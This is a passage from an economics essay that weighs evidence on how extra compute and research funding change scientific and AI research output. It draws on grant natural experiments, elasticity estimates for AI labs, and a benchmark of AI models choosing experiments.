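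Weather forecasting had a similar history. Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody could do the sums fast enough for it to be useful until a team ran a forecast on ENIAC in 1950. The reference lists of computer papers suggest that such cases were common. Their oldest reference was on average 1.3 years older than that of other papers, and it was more likely to be a work that researchers had rediscovered after long neglect.

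Papers that mention computers appeared almost as soon as the machines did. The gains built up gradually, and by the tenth year a typical university was publishing about 25 more of these papers annually, around a tenth of its output. Aldighieri and Malpassi emphasise how quick this was compared with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, whose benefits took decades to appear. It was still slow compared with the pace of AI companies, which release new models every few months.

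The effects also reflect more than one purchase. The median university had installed eight computers by 1971, and computing speeds rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. Ten years after its first installation, a university had therefore usually had several more large increases in computing power.

### Ideas waiting to be tested

The two studies imply very different returns to compute. If XSEDE's elasticity of 0.61 held over a thousandfold increase, output would rise 68-fold. The arrival of computers increased computing power about a thousandfold for the calculations they could do, but publications rose by only 31% even in the subjects that gained most. The comparison is crude, because researchers had to share the early machines and computers couldn't do other parts of the work, such as writing papers. But it is a good reason not to apply an elasticity estimated from small changes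 to a very large funding increase.

What the researchers had ready helps explain the difference. Every XSEDE project already had a team, working code and a plan that reviewers had approved. It lacked only some of the computer time, so an extra hour went straight into an experiment already designed. A subject that got its first computer in 1955 had some problems ready for it, such as Richardson's, but its researchers had to learn programming and find new questions before they could use the machine for much else.

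For AI, this suggests that a sudden increase in compute will help most, and soonest, where researchers have a queue of ideas they lack the compute to test. A lab with hundreds of promising experiments on hold could start them as soon as the chips arrive. A lab that has already run most of its good experiments will need new ideas first, and in the meantime it may spend much of the compute on larger training runs.

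The early gains might then fade as researchers work through the queue, unless the results give them new ideas quickly enough to refill it. Neither study can show whether this happens, because XSEDE's shortages were too small and universities kept buying better computers throughout the period when gains might have faded.

It is also unclear how well paper counts measure progress in AI. Academics can publish modest results, but a frontier lab needs methods that improve its models, and it keeps many of its best results secret. XSEDE users wrote more papers without any detectable rise in citations per paper. If a lab's researchers ran more experiments that were no more useful on average, the lab would still benefit, but its software progress might not speed up in proportion.

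### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in 2024, might provide a natural experiment on AI research itself. It gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. Federal agencies and companies contribute the resources, including supercomputers and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The first awards, in May 2024, gave computing time to 35 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said 50 projects had received positive reviews but there weren't yet enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research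 Resource*.

After two years, the pilot had supported nearly 600 research projects, according to Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*. NSF now puts the number at over 800, with more than 25 private partners. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

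NSF presents the pilot as proof of the impact of a national approach, but these figures count recipients and don't show what the same people would have achieved without NAIRR. Adding up the value of their results wouldn't isolate NAIRR's effect either. *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure* (Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues, 2024) compared the value of what XSEDE's users produced with the cost of running it, but some of those users would have found computer time elsewhere.

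Many of the projects also use AI to study something else. Aldighieri and Malpassi did some of the computing for their history of early computers through the NAIRR pilot, but finishing that history sooner wouldn't show that AI research had sped up. An evaluation would have to separate such projects from work on AI methods, then compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. The 15 or so projects that reviewers liked in 2024 but NSF couldn't immediately supply with computing power are the right kind of comparison group, but there are far too few of them. With hundreds of projects a year, NSF could build a much larger group by keeping its reviewers' scores and tracking the applicants it turns away.

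## Natural experiments with research money in other sciences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more medical research than any other organisation. Its reviewers score each application, and its institutes fund the best-scoring ones until their budgets run out. The NIH keeps records of rejected applicants as well as successful ones, so economists can find thousands of scientists who narrowly missed a grant and look up what they went on to publish. The US Department of Energy and the US Air Force run similar competitions for small companies. AI companies presumably reject many of their own researchers' requests for chips, but they don't publish records of those decisions.

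The size of the effects in these studies probably doesn't carry over to AI. Most of the money paid for people and laboratory work, and many biology experiments take months regardless of spending. But similar funding had a large effect on some recipients and almost none on others, and the reasons for that difference are more likely to carry over.

### When the losers find other money

Economists usually compare the applicants on either side of NIH's funding line with a method called regression discontinuity. They plot later output against the score and look for a jump at the line. If there is no jump, the grants made no difference. To check that nobody moved favoured applications over the line, they also test whether the applicants' output before the decision jumps there, which it shouldn't.

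Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied this approach to all applications for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant was worth roughly $1.7 million, yet winning one led to only one additional paper over the next five years. That was an increase of 7%, so these scientists would have published about 14 papers anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, they also studied NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, which led to about one additional paper too, a 20% increase for these younger researchers.

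Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant often get money from someone else. If half the rejected applicants replaced the grant in full, the comparison would show only half the effect of having the money. The 7% is therefore a fair estimate of what NIH adds by picking one established scientist over another, but a poor guide to what would happen if all research money doubled.

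NIH institutes also sometimes fund applications out of order, so the funding line is less strict than the method ideally requires. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, concludes that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many science funding systems, which is a reason for more caution about the 20%.

### Small companies with few alternatives

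The Department of Energy's grants for small businesses had much larger effects. A company first competes for up to $150,000, which pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for up to $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants there will be.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that the first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. The grant seems to have worked by letting companies build something that investors could judge for themselves, and probably not by signalling quality to investors.

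The effect on patents is harder to estimate. Howell (2019) studied the U.S. Department of Energy's grants for energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy, using data on more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. The report's summary gives an increase of about 250% in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. But the coefficient is about 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, so companies that won grants had about 2.5 times as many citation-weighted patents as those that didn't, an increase of about 150%. A second statistical model, which gives less weight to the few companies with heavily cited patents, gives an increase of only about 30%. Both models show a clear gain, but the first estimate is about five times the second.

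Young companies gained most from the first grant. The table shows its effect on the number of patents companies applied for within three years. The rows overlap because Howell split the sample by age in two ways.

| Age of company | Winners' patents compared with losers' | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 12 times as many | Yes |
| More than 2 years | 1.75 times | No |
| Up to 9 years | 4.5 times | Yes |
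| More than 9 years | 0.62 times | No |

The figure of 12 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 26, and very young companies would probably have had few patents without the grant. Still, the pattern is consistent with older companies being able to pay for the work in other ways. Companies that had already won more than two of the department's grants also gained much less from another one. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this and related research, concludes that the grants seem to displace private investment among larger companies that win many such awards.

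Part of the gain in patents may come from the venture capital that followed the grant, so dividing the extra patents by the $150,000 grant alone would exaggerate the return.

The second grant, of up to $1 million, doubled citation-weighted patents, a much smaller effect per dollar than the first grant's, and had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. This suggests sharply diminishing returns, though the two grants are hard to compare. Each competition had too few applicants for the threshold method, so Howell compared winners and losers directly, which, if anything, overstates the grant's effect. NBER also notes that almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. The second grant may have had little effect because many of the most promising companies didn't apply for it.

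### Large companies that are short of cash

Large companies can also respond strongly if they don't have much cash. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2022) examines what drug companies did after Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, expanded to cover prescription drugs taken at home. Congress passed this change, called Part D, in 2003, and it took effect in 2006.

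Part D promised more money to companies that sold drugs to the elderly, but it also gave them a reason to develop more drugs for the elderly. Krieger and colleagues separated the two effects by using the time left on each company's patents. For example, two companies might each sell one drug for osteoporosis and one for childhood asthma. The first company's osteoporosis patent has many years left and its asthma patent is about to expire, while the reverse is true for the second company. The first will profit from Part D for years, and the second will gain very little. They have similar opportunities to develop new drugs, so if the first increases its research more than the second, the cause is probably the extra cash.

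Companies that gained more from Part D started developing more drugs, including drugs for children. For each 1% increase in R&D spending, they developed between 1% and 1.6% more chemically novel drugs, but at most 0.3% more close copies of existing ones. Among publicly traded companies, only those that had held little cash before the change responded.

A drug that is one standard deviation more novel is 24% less likely to win approval, although its patents are worth about 10% more. Krieger and colleagues argue that companies avoid novel drugs because a failure could force them to raise money from outside investors on bad terms. A failure is less likely to have that effect on a company with more cash coming in.

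This study counts drugs entering development, which is an early measure of success. About one in ten drug candidates is approved, and getting from discovery to market takes around ten years. An elasticity above 1 at this stage therefore doesn't mean that doubling a company's R&D spending would more than double its number of new medicines.

If frontier labs behave like drug companies, a funding round should change research much more at a lab worried about running out of money than at one with $100 billion in the bank. The comparison may not hold, because a cash-rich AI lab may still be unable to get enough chips. In that case, a sudden delivery of compute could have a large effect even though more cash would not.

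### Where the money pushes research

Part D also shows how the source of money can affect the direction of research. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla studied the same reform in *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation* and found little evidence that it led companies to try new scientific approaches. They looked at how companies responded to a larger market for certain drugs, while Krieger and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict theirs, looked at how companies responded to having more cash. Both could be right if cash makes companies more willing to take risks, while the prospect of higher sales draws them towards approaches they already know will work.

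Krieger and colleagues measured novelty mainly by a drug's chemical structure, while Dranove and colleagues looked at whether anyone had used the scientific approach before. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Krieger and colleagues got similar results when they counted drugs aimed at new biological targets. For AI, the two studies' results would imply that money from investors leads to riskier research than a surge in customer demand does, but a single reform in another industry is weak evidence.

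The effect of funding also depends on how tightly the funder specifies the work. The Air Force used to invite small companies to solve narrow problems, such as finding a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. According to an NBER paper, winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, to patent, and to have the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

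The open competitions attracted younger companies with less experience of defence contracts, which explains part of the difference. But even among companies that entered both kinds of competition, the open awards had larger effects. Conventional awards also increased innovation more when their topics were less specific.

A funder that wants work on a specific topic may have to pay a lot for it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, with about $2 million to $3 million available in each. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each competition's subject, then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much more money it takes to attract them to a less familiar subject.

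*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that changing a scientist's research by 30% takes about $4 million in expected funding, more than NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), describes a change of one standard deviation as qualitatively small, but estimates that it would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Scientists mostly entered competitions close to their existing research. In the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity is about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

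Myers estimated the grants' effect on winners by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more and moved closer to the funder's subject, but both changes faded after four to five years. The published version of the study suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the additional cost.

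These costs are probably lower inside an AI company. NIH's scientists choose their own subjects after long, specialised training, while a company can reassign its staff, and many AI methods work across several subjects. The estimates are more relevant to a government or charity that wants established academics to move into a new area of AI.

### Gains to a whole field

The studies described so far follow the people or companies that received the money, so they leave out any benefit to others who learn from the results. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing whole areas of research.

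Their method relies on a quirk in NIH's rules. Committees organised by scientific topic score the applications, but institutes organised mostly by disease pay for them. Each institute ranks its applications by how they scored relative to others reviewed by the same committee. An application that happened to face strong competition in its committee can therefore miss out, while an equally good one from another committee gets funded.

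Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology. Each has five applications close to the funding line, each asking for $2 million. If each application had an even chance of being funded, each area would get $5 million on average. Instead, two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications are funded, so cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology gets $1 million more. The researchers use such windfalls as their natural experiment, after controlling for the applications' scores. An area's windfall in one year was unrelated to its funding in the years before and after, as it should be if the windfalls were random.

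The data cover 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, grouped into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year. An extra $10 million in NIH funding for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. This figure accounts for companies that cut back their own research because NIH was funding something similar. For an average area, it implies that 1% more funding leads to about 0.44% more patents (an elasticity of 0.44). The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to just over five patents.

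About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so looking only at the intended disease would have missed a large part of the benefit.

Patents citing the funded research were slow to appear. Only 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on track to reach almost 40%. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

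A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives 3.6 patents per $10 million instead of 2.7. One possible reason is reverse causation, with money going to areas that were already promising. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a windfall can only pay for projects scientists have already planned, because it arrives after they have applied, whereas money they know about in advance draws some of them into the area. The two estimates are too imprecise to show whether expected money produces more patents than unexpected money. If it does, AI labs should benefit, since they usually sign contracts for new chips well before the chips arrive and can plan and hire in the meantime.

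### Doubling the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). This growth of about 15% a year would be slow for an AI company but was extraordinary for a public agency. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, concludes that the doubling did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research.

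This is weaker evidence than the comparisons above, because the NIH doubling had no control group. Even a successful doubling might have been easy to miss. If the whole budget had the elasticity of 0.44 that Azoulay and colleagues' estimate implies, output would have risen by about 35%, spread over many years, in a field that was growing anyway.

The harm done when the growth stopped is clearer. Universities had expanded and hired many young researchers, whose salaries often depended on winning grants. When the budget levelled off after 2003, more people were competing for the money, and younger researchers fared especially badly.

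A flat budget can cause a squeeze like this even without cuts. Suppose every grant lasts four years and an agency has been starting 15% more grants each year. When its budget stops growing, most of the money is already committed, so the agency can only replace the grants that are ending. It started fewer grants four years ago, so the number of new grants falls by about a third in the first year. This doesn't affect researchers who already have grants, but it sharply lowers the chances of those applying for the first time. AI labs with long compute contracts could face a similar squeeze if their funding stopped growing.

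### Sudden cuts

The economist Tania Babina and colleagues studied how cuts in federal funding affected the researchers who relied on it. They linked the employees on all grants at 22 American universities to tax records, patents and publications. According to NBER's summary, a cut reduced the number of papers, especially papers on basic science and papers in leading journals. It also nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up, but doubled the chance of being an inventor on a patent.

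Patents rose after the cuts partly because researchers turned to companies for money, so the rise doesn't mean that the cuts made them more inventive. Companies often claim rights to the results of the research they fund, while federal agencies typically don't. More of the results therefore ended up in patents that the companies controlled, and fewer in papers that anyone could read or start-ups that the researchers owned.

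The unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study also found other money, and judging by their paper counts, one might conclude that they had lost very little. Babina and colleagues' results suggest that replacement money can change who benefits from research even when it keeps the research going. Anyone who evaluated a funding cut by counting only patents would have got the direction of its effect on open science wrong.

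The American research cuts of 2025 are too recent to judge by this kind of evidence. If patents follow grants as slowly as they followed past NIH grants, much of the effect on private companies won't be visible until well into the 2030s.

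## Estimates from the spending and results of AI companies

Unlike the grant studies, the records of AI companies cover the relevant chips, researchers and models. But they offer weaker comparisons, because no funding line or rationing formula decides which lab gets more money. Instead, labs mostly get more money after they succeed. Economists' estimates from these records differ widely.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

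Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a cost-conscious lab will use more chips per researcher, and how many more depends on how well chips can do the researchers' job. In symbols,

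ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, L is labour, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour, a lab with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and compute will take up more of its budget. With σ = 0.5 it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget will shrink.

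Fitting this equation gives an elasticity of 2.58, so chips and researchers look like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then fit the version in which research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, and get −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra experiments are useless without extra researchers, and vice versa.

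Suppose a lab suddenly gets ten times the research compute but keeps the same staff and the same size of training run. If compute and staff are weighted equally, its research effort rises 4.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, and doesn't rise at all when the elasticity is zero.

The two versions give different results because the computing needed for a near-frontier experiment grew faster than the price of computing fell. A given amount of computing became cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as companies do when a good substitute for labor gets cheaper. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on those too, as companies do when something they can't replace goes up in price.

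The results also depend heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, only a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so research compute in both regressions is training compute divided by three.

The compute version therefore measures training compute per employee, which could have risen for many reasons, including investors' enthusiasm for larger models. The near-frontier version holds training compute fixed, which also fixes research compute, so only the number of employees can vary. Its result near zero means that labs with a given amount of training compute didn't employ fewer people when pay was high relative to chip prices. This version explains 98% of the variation in the data, partly because training compute appears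 on both sides of the equation.

The ratio is doubtful. Josh You of Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, though the press report may have defined training more broadly. If the ratio were wrong but never changed, the error would alter only the constant, not the estimates. But if labs ran 1% more experiments per frontier training run for every 1% fall in the relative price of compute, both estimates would be too low by 1, and the correct values would be 3.58 and 0.90. At 0.90, ten times the compute would raise research effort almost threefold, even in the near-frontier version.

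Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | Elasticity, compute version | Elasticity, near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages in place of labs' own pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 and the main result is above it. If 0.89 is right, then in the compute version too, a shortage of researchers would eventually hold back a lab with plenty of chips. The price data are also patchy, since many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and the labs' exact mix of chips is partly guesswork.

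The last row of the table uses local wages for skilled workers to address a common cause of higher pay and greater chip use. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, a lab may both pay them more and give them more chips, which will look like substitution in the regression. Local wages should avoid this problem because they are largely outside a lab's control. But they don't remove the shared upward trend if local wages, training runs and AI budgets all grew over the same decade.

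Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

### Reading the value of compute from budgets

A simpler approach is to look at how a lab divides its research budget. If the last dollar spent on chips adds more to research than the last dollar spent on staff, the lab should move money from staff to chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that, at that point, compute's share of research spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the rest is mostly compute, the elasticity is about 0.67.

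This requires managers to know what extra chips would achieve and to be able to buy them at the going price. Neither is certain just after a funding shock. While a lab waits for a data centre, its suppliers limit how much it can spend on computing, so its budget shares may be far from the ones it would choose.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the same reasoning but get a much lower elasticity of 0.2. In official US statistics for 2017, pay came to about 80% of the value added by companies that sell scientific research services, and they attribute the other 20% to computing. Most such companies probably use far less computing per employee than a frontier lab does, so a figure below 0.67 isn't surprising.

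They then check whether the formula

output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

can reproduce five decades of AI progress. K is the total power of the computers in the United States, L is the number of people working as computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a constant that sets the height of the curve. They compare the prediction with AI papers, AI patents, the ratings of chess programs, two standard benchmarks, and an index of their own that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets.

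The formula explains 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents, and between 66% and 79% in the other measures. These percentages are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because everything in the data grows fairly smoothly. If output grew at a constant rate, a formula whose growth rate was off by a quarter would still explain 94% of the variation.

The growth rates are more informative. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, while papers and patents doubled every ten. With an elasticity of 0.2, the growth in computing power would by itself account for all the growth in papers and patents, and the growing number of researchers would have contributed nothing. Papers and patents have mostly fallen short of the formula's predictions in the last decade.

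Benchmark results have done the opposite. Douglas and Verstyuk's index doubles about every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI has been using a growing share of US computers, so K understates the growth in computing for AI. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. If so, an elasticity of 0.2 could still be right, but one well above 0.2 could also explain the faster growth.

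Reverse causation is probably less of a problem here than in the lab data. K grew almost entirely because computing got cheaper, and for most of those fifty years AI accounted for too little of the demand for computing to have much effect on its price.

### Longer tasks and a slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on experiments and training, converted into computing operations, grew at nearly the same rate.

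Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that this was cause and effect. They start from

growth in task length = η × (growth in training compute + growth in software level),

where η is the elasticity of task length with respect to training compute when methods don't change. They then assume that experimental compute is the only input to software progress. In the standard research equation, software eventually grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the rate of its input. If a lab always divides its compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, then

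growth in task length = η × (1 + λ/(1 − φ)) × growth in compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. A one-off jump in compute permanently increases this length, but it then grows at its old rate, which is another level effect.

The argument requires η to be constant. A test of this assumption used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, with η at about 0.45, so a model trained with ten times the compute could do tasks about 2.8 times as long. The trend showed some signs of flattening among the largest models.

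Task length and OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate, so tasks became roughly ten times as long while compute grew tenfold. If the theory is right, larger training runs multiplied task length by 2.8, and better software, discovered with the extra experimental compute, multiplied it by another 3.5.

The test covers only the effect of larger training runs. It does not check the assumption that extra experiments produced the better software. The two trends would have looked the same if the software had come mainly from a growing number of researchers, or if investors had paid for more compute as tasks got longer.

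The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts.

The delays could be longer still if the flattening among the largest models is real. In that case, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Allowing for human researchers works the other way, but only slightly, since halving compute growth would then reduce growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. (That calculation seems to give labour the weight of 0.67 that the original estimate gave to compute. With the weights the right way round, the reduction would be closer to 50%.)

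These dates all depend on spending plans that can change quickly. The model also excludes any speed-up from AI systems doing research, so it becomes less reliable as they do more of it.

A cut can also slow research less if a lab's compute is growing fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes an elasticity of 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. At full speed, a lab puts half of its compute into research and the period lasts 18 months. If the lab puts in only a quarter, the period lasts 22.1 months. With a fixed stock of chips, the same cut would have added more than seven months. But compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages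 than a faster lab would.

### What ten times the compute would achieve

The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute at five elasticities that researchers have used for AI, assuming each elasticity stays constant throughout the increase.

| Elasticity | Effect of ten times the compute | Output | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | Papers, patents and benchmark results across the field | Estimated from pay in US research services (Douglas and Verstyuk) |
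| 0.4 | 2.5 times | Research speed | Elicited from AI researchers |
| 0.45 | 2.8 times | Research speed | Working value in the dispute over Anthropic's speed-up |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Pace of capability gains | Assumed (Gan) |
| 0.67 | 4.7 times | Research effort | Estimated from how AI developers divide their spending |

These figures don't all measure the same output, so the range from 1.6 to 4.7 is not a confidence interval. Research effort, for example, has to be adjusted for the parallelisation penalty to give research speed. If λ is 0.5, the elasticity of 0.67 for effort becomes about 0.34 for speed, and ten times the compute makes research only about 2.2 times as fast. The 0.45 in the table is unrelated to the η of 0.45 above, which describes the effect of a larger training run using existing methods.

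None of these estimates comes from observing a lab that received ten times the compute while its staff stayed the same. The cost-share method is particularly unsuited to such a large change because it gives the elasticity at a lab's current mix of chips and people. If chips and people are hard to substitute for each other, the elasticity falls as chips become more plentiful relative to people.

### Why steady growth hides the causes

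Suppose a lab's compute quadruples every year, its staff doubles, and its research output also doubles. Output might depend only on compute, with an elasticity of 0.5, since the square root of four is two. It might depend only on staff, with an elasticity of 1. Or it might depend on both, with elasticities of 0.25 for compute and 0.5 for staff. All three explanations fit the records, and another ten years of the same growth wouldn't help to choose between them. But if the lab suddenly received ten times the compute and hired nobody, output would rise 3.2-fold if only compute mattered, not at all if only staff mattered, and 1.8-fold if both did.

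Real labs are close to this example. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year and frontier labs' staff is growing two- to threefold a year.

One estimate combines all the inputs into a single measure of research effort and compares its growth with the improvement in software. It assumes that both triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. At that return, a lab that permanently doubles its effort will eventually have software twice as good as it would otherwise have had. But the rate of software improvement is uncertain. At the highest rate listed, tenfold a year, the return is 2.1, and doubling the effort eventually makes the software more than four times as good. The calculation also assumes that the research effort caused the software progress, and it can't show whether chips or people mattered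 more.

The growth has recently become less even. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A jump like that could help economists separate the effects of the inputs, if labs published what happened to their research afterwards. The comparison would still not be clean, because OpenAI presumably gave its coding models more compute when they became good enough to justify it.

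### Randomising compute budgets

A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper trial inside a lab, with AI agents in place of human researchers. A lab could set many copies of the same agent to work on the same problem, give each a randomly chosen number of chips, and compare the results.

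A trial to estimate the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour would have to give teams very different amounts of compute. With equal weights on chips and labour, doubling the compute raises research effort 1.47-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and 1.41-fold if it is 1, so a trial would need a huge number of teams to detect the difference. With ten times the compute, research effort rises 4.6-fold and 3.2-fold respectively.

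Cheap trials also have to use small models, so they can't show whether the methods they test would work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this question. If the methods fail on large models, a team with a small budget might look highly productive until the lab tried its ideas in a frontier training run. The lab would have to pay for some of those runs to find out.

### Whether better experiments can replace compute

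In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied substitution experimentally by giving everyone the same compute and varying who decided how to use it.

The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research. To keep them secret, Jaffe and Sherburn published only an example that isn't in the test. In it, the researcher must pick the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a messy pool of five billion in nine languages. The researcher, human or AI, describes each experiment in words. The same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the results for every researcher, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

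Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard. They scored each AI model by how much compute it needed to match that attempt. If the expert took 40 hours to get a result and a model matches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so choosing experiments well can save more than half of the compute on these problems. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

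Although newer models reached a known standard sooner, their final results did not clearly improve at a faster rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and compared only the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Better models needed less compute to reach a given score, but they were also more likely to benefit from extra compute. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its result in the last 10 of 40 hours in 43% of attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5, an older model.

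In a further test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. At their price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the chip cost $100, so the extra thinking cost more than the chip time it could have saved. Extra thinking would probably be a much better trade at a frontier lab, where a single experiment might use thousands of chips without necessarily requiring more thought.

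The savings are in time on one chip. A funding shock instead buys more chips, which don't let a researcher go through more rounds of learning from results in the same period. A multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a lab could give up half its chips and keep working at the same speed.

The problems are also tidier than most research at a lab, because each comes with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final AI solutions they classified, and none of the human ones, contained a component new to the research literature. The experiment therefore tests how well models choose among variations on known methods, but not whether they can pick a promising new direction.

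Jaffe and Sherburn also use their trend to estimate whether AI could sustain the acceleration of its own development. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equivalent to about 15% more experimental compute per point. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out when they concluded that AI's contribution was still below the threshold. With it included, progress could sustain itself over most of the range they consider plausible for the benefit of more capable AI researchers, but only in a lab where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the research budget still pays for human researchers, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

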